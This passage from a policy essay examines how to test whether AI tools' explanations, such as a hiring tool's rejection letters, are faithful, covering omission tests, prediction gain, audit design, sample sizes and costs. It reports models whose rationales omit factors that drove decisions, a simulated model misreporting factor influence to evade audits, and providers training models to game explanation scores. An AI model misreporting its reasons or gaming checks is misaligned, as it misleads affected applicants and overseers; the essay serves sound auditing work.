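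The hospital would have to adapt the method in three ways. The auditor would have to add employment gaps to the list of factors, because they aren't a protected characteristic and Barach acknowledges that the method misses any factor the auditor doesn't supply. The auditor would also have to compare the result with the tool's own rationale, which the method doesn't examine. Finally, the auditor would need more than two queries, because a language model's answers vary. Suppose the hospital runs each version of the nurse's application 20 times, and the tool rejects her 18 times with the gap and 3 times without it. If the rationale never mentions the gap, these results are strong evidence that her letter left out a fact that mattered.

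### How the format of a test affects its result

How a tester presents the cases can matter as much as the fact being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent language models, mostly about job applications, loans and emergency patients. In the main tests, they changed only the names and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. They found no significant difference by race or sex in any of their 36 planned comparisons.

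The order of the list affected the rankings, with people listed first ranking 0.11 places higher on average. This was a difference of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049. The estimates are too uncertain to show that order mattered more, but its effect was at least comparable. If the hospital's tool ranks applicants in batches, the tester should put each edited application back in the same batch and position. Otherwise an applicant might advance just because she moved up the list.

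Putting both versions of an application side by side is a worse idea. When four applications differed in only one detail, whether the name, a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. A test like this produces no reversals, so it can't reveal an omission. The format can also give the test away. When Vohra and Ravikiran later asked the models what the requests were for, the models described 89 percent of the side-by-side comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but none of the applications shown singly. Edited cases should therefore go in one at a time, mixed with ordinary work if possible.

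These results don't overturn those of Karvonen and Marks, who found differences only when they made the prompts more realistic. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts. The models have also changed. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, while the newer models showed either no clear difference or a preference for Black names of up to 3 points. Changing the name may well reverse fewer decisions in some current tools than it did in 2025.

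That would not show that explanations have become more faithful, because Vohra and Ravikiran asked only for numbers and Gao and colleagues only for a yes or no, which left no explanations to check. It does mean that an omission rate holds only for the model that was tested. If the provider replaces the model behind the hospital's tool, the 90 percent figure no longer describes the letters applicants receive, and the hospital has to run its 400 applications again.

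## Testing whether an explanation predicts other decisions

An omission rate covers only the factor the tester chose to edit. Another kind of test checks whether people can use an explanation to predict the tool's other decisions. A recruiter who reads that the tool rejected a nurse for short ward experience will expect it to reject a similar applicant with eight months on a ward and to put forward one with five years. If the tool does something else, the explanation misled her, and a tester can record that without knowing the real factor.

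Prediction gain is how much better an observer predicts a tool's outputs on related cases after reading its explanation. Researchers call the underlying property simulatability, because the observer tries to simulate the tool. Chen and colleagues measured how well people predicted a model's answers with an explanation. But observers can often predict well without one, so an explanation deserves credit only for how much it improves their predictions. Most recruiters, for example, would guess without an explanation that a tool will reject a nurse who has no licence.

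### The procedure

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured that added value as follows:

1. Give the model a case, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Find a related case. Mayne and colleagues mostly used real cases from the same dataset that differed in one or two facts.
3. Show an observer the original case, the model's answer and the related case, and ask how the model will answer the related case.
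4. Ask the same question again, this time with the explanation included.
5. Run the model on the related case and check both predictions.
6. Repeat this for many pairs, and calculate the share of correct predictions with and without explanations.

The observers were five language models. Each query to a language model can start afresh, so the same model can make predictions both with and without the explanation. A recruiter who has read an explanation can't forget it, so a test with people needs two groups.

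The score is the normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose explanations raise an observer's accuracy in predicting a system's decisions from 70 to 79 percent. The gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the score is 9 / 30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30 percent of the observer's errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

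The 30 percent is a net figure. Over 1,000 pairs, the observer would be wrong 300 times without explanations and 210 times with them. The explanations might have corrected 90 wrong predictions and done no harm, or corrected 150 and made 60 correct ones wrong. The score is the same in both cases, so a tester should report how many predictions the explanations corrected and how many they made wrong.

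Small tests are also imprecise. With 150 corrected and 60 spoiled out of 1,000 pairs, the 95 percent interval for the normalised gain is about 22 to 37 percent. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, it is about 10 to 46 percent, which is too wide to separate most bidders for a contract.

### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven tasks. In six tasks, the models predicted heart disease, diabetes, whether breast cancer would return, whether an employee would leave, whether a bank customer would open a deposit, and whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. In the seventh, they chose which people a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

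Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with normalised gains from 11 to 37 percent. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Pairs where every observer erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
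| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers were wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little too strong, because the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

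The average also combines very different results across tasks. The normalised gain was 43 percent for diabetes but only 6 percent for the crash dilemmas, where the explanations of several models made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B scored −30 percent). A provider that reports only an overall figure could be hiding a task on which its explanations mislead people.

#### What another model's guess earns

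Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's own explanations predict its decisions better than another model's explanations do. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9 percent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 percent with the replacements. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack.

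An auditor should give at least as much weight to how well the replacement explanations did. The outside model had no access to how the first one had decided, so it could only write a plausible case for the same answer, yet its explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Models may weigh facts in similar ways, so that a guess is often right. The observers also predicted too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without an explanation, and 12 to 20 percent with one. Almost any text that defends the original answer might reduce this error somewhat.

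If a hospital finds that a hiring tool's rationales improve recruiters' predictions of the tool's other decisions by 30 percent, it should repeat the test with rationales from another model. If those improve predictions by 29 percent, recruiters learn hardly anything from the tool's own rationales that they could not learn from a good guess.

### Later results

Mayne and colleagues ran their tests in January 2026, and providers have released newer models since. Later studies mostly cover open models, which anyone can download and run, so these studies don't show whether the newest commercial models give better explanations.

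Some other evidence from 2026 is similar. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports normalised gains of 23 to 33 percent for the written reasoning of two small Qwen3 models after various kinds of training. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both human participants and AI judges, although the size of the effect depended on who was predicting and how the researchers built the related cases.

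The least favourable result comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI investigator searched models' responses to a wide range of prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

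Karvonen and colleagues then gave observers the whole exchange and asked whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Adding the model's explanation didn't help any of the five observers, whether the model was Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They suggest that the kind of task may explain why their result differs from Mayne and colleagues'. Their cases were mistakes and oddities in open-ended text, while Mayne and colleagues used yes-or-no judgements about short, standardised descriptions.

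The task also mattered in an earlier study, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement in predicting its medical suggestions.

A hiring tool falls somewhere between these cases. Its output is a yes or no, but its input is long, untidy applications. Explanations may also work worst for the decisions that surprise a recruiter, which are the ones she most needs explained. Karvonen and colleagues selected surprising cases and found that explanations gave no benefit.

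### Silence about race and gender

These gains seem to conflict with Karvonen and Marks's finding that hiring justifications never mentioned race or gender, even when changing the name reversed the decision. In Mayne and colleagues' income task, however, changes in sex, race or age were not linked to more misleading explanations. All five observers erred about 1.6 times as often when a person's education changed as when it didn't, but the ratio was close to 1 for sex, race and age. Mayne and colleagues infer that misleading explanations come mainly from models' difficulty in describing how they use complicated facts, rather than from concealed social bias.

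Both findings can be true, because an average gain can coexist with complete silence about one factor. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 pairs of applications. In 100 of them the related case closes an employment gap, and in 15 of those 100 the verdict reverses. The rationales never mention gaps, so observers get all 15 wrong:

| | Correct without rationale | Correct with rationale | Normalised gain |
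|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales never mention gaps | 700 | 790 | 30% |
| Rationales mention gaps whenever they matter | 700 | 805 | 35% |

On the prediction test, a tool that always hides the gap and one that always discloses it differ by only five percentage points, less than the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. On the omission test, the tool that hides the gap would have a rate of 100 percent and the tool that discloses it would have a rate of zero.

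The two studies also count different things. Karvonen and Marks looked at résumés on which the decision had reversed, so an explanation that didn't mention race was certain to have left out a factor in the decision. Mayne and colleagues counted wrong predictions across all pairs in which race changed. If a change of race rarely alters the answer, an explanation that ignores race rarely causes a wrong prediction, and the ratio stays near 1.

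The tasks differ too. A model that estimates incomes in 1994 can openly treat a person's sex as evidence, and one explanation by Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed the pay gap between men and women at length. In the hiring tests, the instructions told models not to discriminate. But even in that income case, the explanation left something out. The model predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000, and reversed its answer when she became Black and divorced. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. (Both changed at once, so the test doesn't show which one mattered.)

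In a clearer example from the crash dilemmas, GPT-5.2 let a car hit a barrier and kill the four men inside rather than swerve into four women. It explained that holding course is generally better than steering into pedestrians. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men.

In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, some hiring models mentioned gender or race so often that the search for omitted factors excluded those factors, although the count included statements denying that gender or race played a role.

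*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes this kind of omission as possible incompleteness. A text can contain enough for an observer to reproduce the model's answer and still omit a cue that influenced it. That describes the text fairly, but it doesn't help an applicant whose result depended on the omitted cue. The hospital needs both tests, because a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

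### Choosing observers, cases and a baseline

A provider can raise its score by using weaker observers. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, explanations raised the accuracy of one observer, Qwen3-32B, from 65.0 to 76.9 percent, a normalised gain of 34 percent. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate both with and without explanations, but its accuracy rose only from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, a normalised gain of 23 percent. The observers largely agreed on which models gave the best explanations, so scores are comparable if every bidder uses the same observers.

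*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that AI observers can also ignore the explanation and rely on what they already know about a task. Hiding the category names makes this harder, but in a test that did so, an "explanation" that only named the model's answer beat every real method. Mayne and colleagues' design should give such an explanation little advantage, because the observer sees the original answer both times. If applicants or recruiters will read the explanations, at least some of the observers should be people.

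The related cases should be close to the original, because Mayne and colleagues found that the gain shrank as more facts changed. Predicting distant cases starts to require information the explanation doesn't give. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs more. An observer then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, and can't do so without knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

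Close cases were easy to find in Mayne and colleagues' datasets, most of which describe each person by 8 to 13 facts. Two real nursing applications differ in dozens of ways, so the hospital would have to use edited cases, with the same precautions as in an omission test. Some edits should change two facts, to catch factors that matter only together. The set should also include enough edited applications whose verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same for 95 percent of them, an observer who always predicts "no change" is right 95 percent of the time, and the score depends on the few cases left.

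The baseline is what observers see before they get the explanation, and changing it can change the measured gain. When Mayne and colleagues hid the model's original answer as well as the explanation, Qwen 3 0.6B went from the lowest gain in its family to the highest, although its explanations had not improved. The model gave almost everyone the same answer, so observers who saw one answer could already predict most of the others. A provider that reports a gain should therefore say exactly what observers saw each time.

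Random variation lowers every score, since nobody can reliably predict a tool that gives different answers to the same input. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and estimated that an observer who always knew its most common answer would score 78 percent, compared with the 36 percent they had measured. Most of the shortfall therefore had causes other than random variation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that testers should not treat single runs as definitive evidence about explanations. The hospital can run each edited application several times and ask observers to predict the most common verdict.

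### What a high score leaves open

An explanation can predict a tool's outputs without describing how the tool works. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point that two systems with different internal structures can give the same output for every input. Suppose one hiring tool adds up points for each qualification, another compares applicants with nurses the hospital hired before, and they always reach the same verdict. An account of the points system would predict both tools' verdicts perfectly but describe only the first tool. A nurse applying for the job may not care about the difference, since she wants to know what would change the verdict, but it might matter to a court that wants to know which procedure a company "actually applied".

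Ordinary applications can also make a false reason look true. If most applicants with employment gaps also have little ward experience, a rationale based on experience will predict many of the tool's decisions even when the tool is responding to the gaps. Testing the tool on applications edited to change one fact but not the other would expose the mistake.

The average is even less informative about a single applicant. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. If the hospital's tool had a normalised gain of 35 percent, the nurse's letter could still be among those that misled every observer. Someone would have to rerun her application to check whether it was.

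### Training for the score

Once buyers ask for a prediction gain, providers will have a reason to train models to raise it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes this kind of score as a training objective, and Mayne and colleagues mention the same possibility. Such training would be useful if it made explanations more accurate in general, but it might improve them only on the kind of case in the test.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let an observer predict their answers to related questions. Some questions contained a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and the observer had to predict the model's answer with the hint removed. Training raised the observer's score on these questions by about 35 points, but raised accuracy on ordinary related questions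 by about 2 points.

The training on hints carried over to new hints and new subjects, so the models had learned more than a few phrases. But Hase and Potts saw no transfer between hints and ordinary questions. The training also helped much less with hints against an answer than with hints in favour of one. In one experiment, the score rose from 34 to 72 percent for hints in favour, but only from 53 to 57 percent for hints against. A hiring tool trained this way might report that a reference from a famous hospital helped an applicant, but still not mention that a gap counted against her.

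Part of the small gain on ordinary questions came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. On two of the four sets of questions, even observers who never saw the reasoning could predict the models' answers better. A provider could exploit this by making its tool cruder. *Self-CTRL* gives the example of a model that refuses any request containing the word "bomb", which is easy to predict but a poor policy. Similarly, a tool that rejected every nurse with less than two years on a ward could have a perfectly accurate explanation but would turn away many good applicants.

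A model can also make its explanations look faithful by mentioning every fact it was given. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tries to prevent this by rewarding a model for mentioning an inserted fact only if the fact changed the decision. A hospital can check for this problem by counting how often explanations cite facts that made no difference to the decision.

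The best evidence of training for the score would be an improvement that disappears on new cases. The hospital needs applications and edits that the provider has never seen, and results for the tool before and after the provider's latest training. Suppose the normalised gains are:

| | Provider's test cases | Hospital's unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 20% | 15% |
| Current version | 60% | 16% |

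The scores are hard to explain unless training fitted the current version to the provider's test. The earlier version did almost as well on the hospital's cases as on the provider's, and the current version improved only on the provider's. Its low score on the hospital's cases would not be enough evidence by itself, because those cases might just be harder.

Other results would strengthen the suspicion. If accuracy without explanations also rose, the tool's decisions may have changed, and the hospital should compare both versions' decisions on the same applications. The gain might also vanish with different observers. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations of their behaviour, the new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. If the prediction gain tripled while nine out of ten rationales still left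 out the employment gap, the hospital would know that the training had not fixed the fault in the nurse's letter.

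## Writing a verification requirement

A hospital could run all of these tests today, but no law, audit or contract term described so far obliges it to. A verification requirement would oblige someone to test explanations for faithfulness and act on the result. Whoever drafts one has to decide which decisions it covers, what claim to test, who runs the test and with what access, how many cases are enough, and what happens when a tool fails.

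### Decisions and claims

The rule should apply whenever a tool's explanation reaches the person affected or the person reviewing the decision, in fields such as hiring, credit, benefits and triage. It should still apply when a human signs off, because a recruiter who believes a false explanation will pass it on. It can exempt tools whose reasons anyone can recalculate. For example, a lender that uses a paper points system needs only arithmetic to show which factor lost an applicant the most points.

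Different measures of faithfulness give conflicting results, so the rule must also state which claim is being tested. For letters to applicants, a sensible default claim is that no fact omitted from the letter would have changed the result. The tester should also report how often letters cite facts that made no difference, because providers could otherwise pass by citing every fact. A deployer that wants to test a different claim, as a lender might, should justify it in writing before seeing the results.

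A regulator could approve explanation methods instead of testing explanations, but an approved method can still produce poor explanations. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) treats faithfulness and robustness as the baseline for every provision of the AI Act that calls for explanations, and scores methods such as SHAP against them. Yet in Blattner and colleagues' tests of lenders' tools, SHAP values worked well only when the tool took their sign into account. Approving methods for calculating feature weights also leaves rationales unchecked.

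### What each kind of access can establish

| What the tester has | What the tester can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One decision and its explanation | Whether the explanation contradicts the decision or the file | Whether the cited fact mattered |
| The ability to resubmit edited cases | Whether changing a fact changes the output today | Whether this is the same tool that made the decision |
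| Logs with the exact prompt and model version | What the tool received, what it produced and what to rerun | Why it produced that output |
| The model's internals | Whether suppressing an internal signal changes the output | The full set of reasons, which nobody can simply read off |

Collecting more letters doesn't help much. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a simple rule together with the region of similar cases where the rule is supposed to hold. Applicants pooling their decisions and explanations can catch a false rule only if several of them fall in the same region. If each region covers one applicant in 10,000, then among 2,000 pooled letters, a region would contain 0.2 other applicants on average, so most letters would have nothing to be compared with. Regions are often far smaller when files contain many facts. The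 paper concludes that groups of users can't audit such explanations and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

The proof assumes that the auditor has to take whatever cases turn up. A tester who can edit and resubmit the nurse's application can create as many similar cases as needed, so the ability to resubmit is more useful than a large number of letters.

Logs connect the test to the original decision. After an error, organisations often can't tell which version of a language model was in use, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a chronological record that reveals tampering. The software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) logs the model, its settings and a hash of every prompt and response. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. By default the software stores only the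 hashes, not the text, so it keeps less personal data. The hospital has to keep the full prompt, because a hash can confirm that an application is the one the model read but can't recreate it.

Access to a model's internals can settle questions that edits to its inputs can't. Karvonen and Marks used such access to show that a preference for certain colleges came mostly from signals associated with race. Most tests of letters don't need this access, so the rule can reserve it for disputes.

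The people who want to test explanations usually have the least access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a typical pattern in which the model's owner has the internals, the organisation using the model has the logs and prompts, and an outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs unless the others cooperate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that outsiders' access to the most advanced systems still depends on the developer's discretion. The rule therefore has to require the deployer to keep complete logs and the provider to accept edited cases.

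### Models that change without notice

Many providers build their tools on a hosted model, which another company runs on its own computers and can change at any time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted-model services every hour for more than four months. They sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave for the first token of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that the model or its hardware has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per service per year. The hosting companies they contacted either didn't reply or wouldn't give details.

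A version number alone may not establish which model is in use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models this way. All nine used version names, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the company's published evaluations. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The hosting company Replicate does better by identifying each version with a hash and keeping old versions available.

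Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for action after a change. A large shift in capability would require a new evaluation, a drift in behaviour on a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation, and a change to a component, such as the system's standing instructions, would require disclosure. Their thresholds are only illustrative. For explanations, the rule could require:

- a full test every year, and whenever the provider changes the model, its instructions or its settings;
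- a short test whenever monitoring suggests an unannounced change, using the informative cases from the last full test to see whether the outputs and rationales are still the same.

Chauvin and colleagues estimate that monitoring one service hourly with their method costs 14 cents a year. The method works only where the host reveals the probabilities, as 23 percent of the services they could reach on one large marketplace did. It also can't show whether a change affected the explanations, so the short test is still needed when monitoring detects a change.

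Models can also become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) named fifteen models, and ten of them were gone by 17 August 2026. If the nurse contests her letter after the hospital's model is gone, nobody can rerun her application. The rule should require the deployer to test a sample of decisions while the model is still running. If a disputed decision can no longer be rerun, the deployer should treat the stated reason as unverified and have a person decide the case afresh.

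### Who tests, and in what confidence

The hospital's own staff can do much of the checking, but outsiders have little reason to trust the result. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the public doesn't see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. External audits may come too late to prevent harm if they happen after a tool is in use. The provider could reasonably test the tool before selling it, and an independent tester could then repeat the test on the hospital's own cases, which the provider has never seen.

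New York's ban on auditors who helped build, sell or use the tool is a good starting point, but auditors still work for clients who usually want the tool to pass. A regulator could assign testers from a list, or rerun a small share of the published tests itself. New York's experience supports rerunning tests, since state auditors found many potential violations that the city had missed.

Confidentiality is rarely a good reason to refuse verification. A tester who submits edited cases learns nothing about the model's weights, and can work inside the hospital's systems so that applicants' files never leave them. If resolving a dispute requires examining the model's instructions or internals, the provider can show them in confidence to an authority or court, as the Court of Justice required in CK's case.

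Contracts can be a bigger obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that banned benchmarking or restricted competitive use in ways that could cover benchmarking. They recommend legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. A verification requirement should go further and make unenforceable any contract term that would prevent the required test.

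### Proof that the declared model produced the explanation

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) warns that a provider whose interests conflict with the applicant's can shape explanations to mislead a checker, and offers a partial remedy from cryptography. A lender first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it then sends an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the recipient confirm, without seeing the weights, that the committed model made the decision and that the lender computed the explanation from that model using a declared version of LIME.

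With standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about an eighth of a second. A version of LIME that first searches for the nearest case with the opposite result took almost five minutes per proof. But the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the datasets described each person with 14 to 23 facts.

The proof shows that the lender followed the declared procedure, but not that the procedure gives faithful explanations. LIME is only an approximation. Yadav and colleagues say that full trust in an explanation also requires faithfulness and resistance to manipulation of the model, neither of which their system provides.

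The limitation is more serious for the hospital's tool. The model generates the text of each rationale, so a proof could show only that the declared model wrote it, and the nurse's false letter would still have a valid proof.

Proofs for language models have also been slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a method that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 100-token rationale would take about three days. Newer work is more promising. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework designed to support a model with 671 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time from 388 seconds for a whole run to a few milliseconds, but increases the proof size from 183 kilobytes to 3.4 megabytes.

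Proofs that take little compute would solve the problem of unannounced changes to a model, because a tester could confirm that the model under test made the decision. A rule could accept them as evidence of which version was used, but it shouldn't accept them as evidence that an explanation is faithful.

### Choosing which facts to test

An auditor with a small budget might test mainly the facts that explanations cite. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show why this is a mistake. In their setting, a model states how much each fact influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces a fact n times, counts how often the answer changes, and penalises the model for the squared difference between its statement and that result. For one fact, the expected penalty is:

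chance of a check × [(stated influence − true influence)² + true influence × (1 − true influence) / n]

The last term is random error in the auditor's estimate, and it adds to the penalty even when the model is honest. Suppose the true influence is 0.5 and the auditor makes three replacements. An honest statement then gets a penalty of 0.25 / 3, or about 0.08, each time the auditor checks it. If the auditor checks facts in proportion to their stated influence, a model that states 0 is never checked and gets no penalty. If the chance of a check is the same whatever the model states, stating 0 gets a penalty of 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33 per check, so the model does better by stating the true influence.

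Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that always chose the statement with the lowest expected penalty. When the chance of a check depended on what the model stated, the model falsely reported that 37 percent of facts had no influence. When the auditor reserved a tenth of the checks for facts chosen regardless of what the model stated, about 98 percent of its statements were truthful.

Real language models behaved similarly when the researchers showed them the expected payoffs, but much less so when they had to work out the incentive themselves. Current models are therefore unlikely to exploit a badly designed audit on their own, but a provider that trained its model against the audit might unintentionally produce the same effect.

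Reserving a tenth of the checks removes the incentive to stay silent, but a tenth may be far too few to measure an omission rate. The tester may need to reserve many more, and shouldn't tell the provider in advance which facts the reserved checks cover.

### Sample size and pass mark

Suppose the rule requires the tester to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the omission rate for a fact is below 5 percent. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, the chance of finding no omissions in n informative cases would be 0.95 to the power n. This first falls below 5 percent when n is 59. A tester who wants to allow for an occasional omission needs more cases:

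| Informative cases needed | Omissions allowed | Edited files, if 15% of edits reverse the output | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 394 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 620 | 44% |
| 153 | 3 | 1,020 | 63% |

All three plans are equally likely to reject a bad tool, but the smallest would also reject many good ones. A tool that leaves out the fact only 2 percent of the time would fail the smallest plan's test seven times out of ten. A provider that trusts its explanations should therefore be willing to pay for the largest plan.

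The tester must choose the plan in advance and report every attempt. A tool with a true rate of 5 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing the smallest plan. If its provider could run the test ten times on new samples and publish only the best result, that chance would rise to about 39 percent.

Random reversals can make a good tool fail. About eight of the hospital's 60 reversals were probably due to chance. If the hospital counted them as informative, even a perfectly faithful tool would appear to have an omission rate of 13 percent. The tester should therefore rerun both versions of each reversed case, perhaps ten times each, and count the case only if the outputs differ in at least eight of the ten. The numbers of edited files in the table are based on the assumption that 15 percent of edits pass this check.

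Some facts seldom change the output. If only 1 percent of edits changed it, the smallest plan would require 5,900 files, more applications than a small clinic might receive in a decade. The rule can limit testing to, say, 1,000 edited files per fact. A tester who reaches the limit would publish the number of reversals and omissions found, without a pass or a fail. Small deployers that use the same model, instructions and settings could rely on a shared test.

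Under a 5 percent limit, a hospital that rejects 60 people a year because of employment gaps could send up to three of them a letter that doesn't mention the gap. A regulator could reasonably set a lower limit for emergency triage, but this would require a larger sample. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 informative cases with no omissions.

### What a test would cost

Businesses will ask about the cost. Crenshaw complained that Colorado published no quantitative estimate of what its draft rules would cost to follow. A rough estimate for testing one fact in the hospital's tool can rest on these assumptions:

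- Each run uses 3,000 tokens of instructions and application and produces 200 tokens. Writing an edited application takes another 3,000 tokens in and 2,000 out.
- The model costs $3 per million tokens in and $12 per million out, the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used in 2025.
- Seventeen percent of edits reverse the output at first, and 15 percent still do after ten more runs of each version.
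- Someone spends three minutes checking each edit, two people spend a minute each on every rationale from an informative case, and planning and reporting take 40 hours. Their time costs $100 an hour.

| | 59 informative cases | 153 informative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files | 394 | 1,020 |
| Runs of the tool | 1,734 | 4,480 |
| Charges for the model | $33 | $85 |
| Staff time | 62 hours | 96 hours |
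| Total | about $6,200 | about $9,700 |

Almost all of the cost is staff time, so cheaper models would hardly reduce it. A specialist firm charging $300 an hour would roughly triple the total. Testing a second fact with the smallest plan would add about 22 hours, or $2,200, because the planning is already done. A large hospital can afford this, but the cost is out of proportion for a clinic that hires two nurses a year. This is another reason to let small deployers share a test or to put the duty on the provider.

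### Publication and consequences

For each fact, the tester should publish the numbers of edited files, informative cases and omissions, along with the tool's version, the date, the rule for what counts as a mention, and the tester's name. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* similarly recommends stating where every result came from and dating any ranking. The applicants' files and the facts the tester plans to check next time stay private.

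The consequences of a failure should depend on what went wrong. Suppose the hospital's test finds 52 confirmed informative cases, and 47 of the rationales don't mention the gap:

- **Correct the notice.** The 47 applicants should get a new letter saying that, without the gap, the tool would have put them forward.
- **Decide again.** If the hospital thinks a gap is a bad reason to reject a nurse, a person should reconsider all 52 applications. The five applicants whose letters did mention the gap got a true explanation of the same bad decision.
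- **Withdraw the explanations.** The hospital should stop sending the tool's rationales until they pass. Where the law requires reasons, it can't simply send none, so a person would have to make the decisions and give reasons for them.
- **Repair the tool.** The provider can change the instructions, retrain the model or prevent it from seeing certain facts. The tester then starts again with new cases.

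Corrections need to be fast, because a corrected letter is of little use once the hospital has filled the post. Colorado's 60-day period for curing violations would be too long for most job applications.

Crenshaw wanted Colorado to treat violations as "knowing" or "repeated" only when they are systemic or remain uncorrected, not when they are isolated errors. A pass mark is a fair way to draw that line, because a failed test would show a pattern, while a single false letter would only need correcting. Penalties should be heaviest for a deployer that skips the test, hides the result or ignores it. If failing an honest test brought a heavier penalty than never running one, few deployers would look hard for omissions.

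Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months to prepare, or for staged compliance dates. Staged dates would suit a verification requirement well, because deployers could start keeping complete logs at once, publish their first tests after a year and have to meet the pass mark a year after that.

### Repair by removing what the explanation doesn't mention

Providers usually try to repair an unfaithful explanation by making it fit the decision. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues published a method that makes the decision fit the explanation. It works as follows:

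1. The tool gives its decision and explanation as usual.
2. A second language model lists the facts in the case, marks the ones that the explanation gives as reasons, and removes all the others from the file.
3. The tool decides again on the shortened file, without seeing the original, and the user receives only this second decision and explanation.

In the nurse's case, the rationale cites ward experience, so the second model would remove the employment gap, and the tool could no longer reject her because of it. The provider needs no access to the model's weights and doesn't have to guess in advance which facts the explanations leave out.

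Luo and colleagues compared how much each fact affected the answer with how often the explanations credited it. A correlation of 1 between the two would be ideal. They also measured the normalised gain. One set of questions contained planted hints about the answer, and the other was designed to bring out social stereotypes:

| Questions and model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Gain before | Gain after |
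|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hints, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.87 | −8.3% | 21.1% |
| Planted hints, Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.92 | −19.0% | 12.5% |
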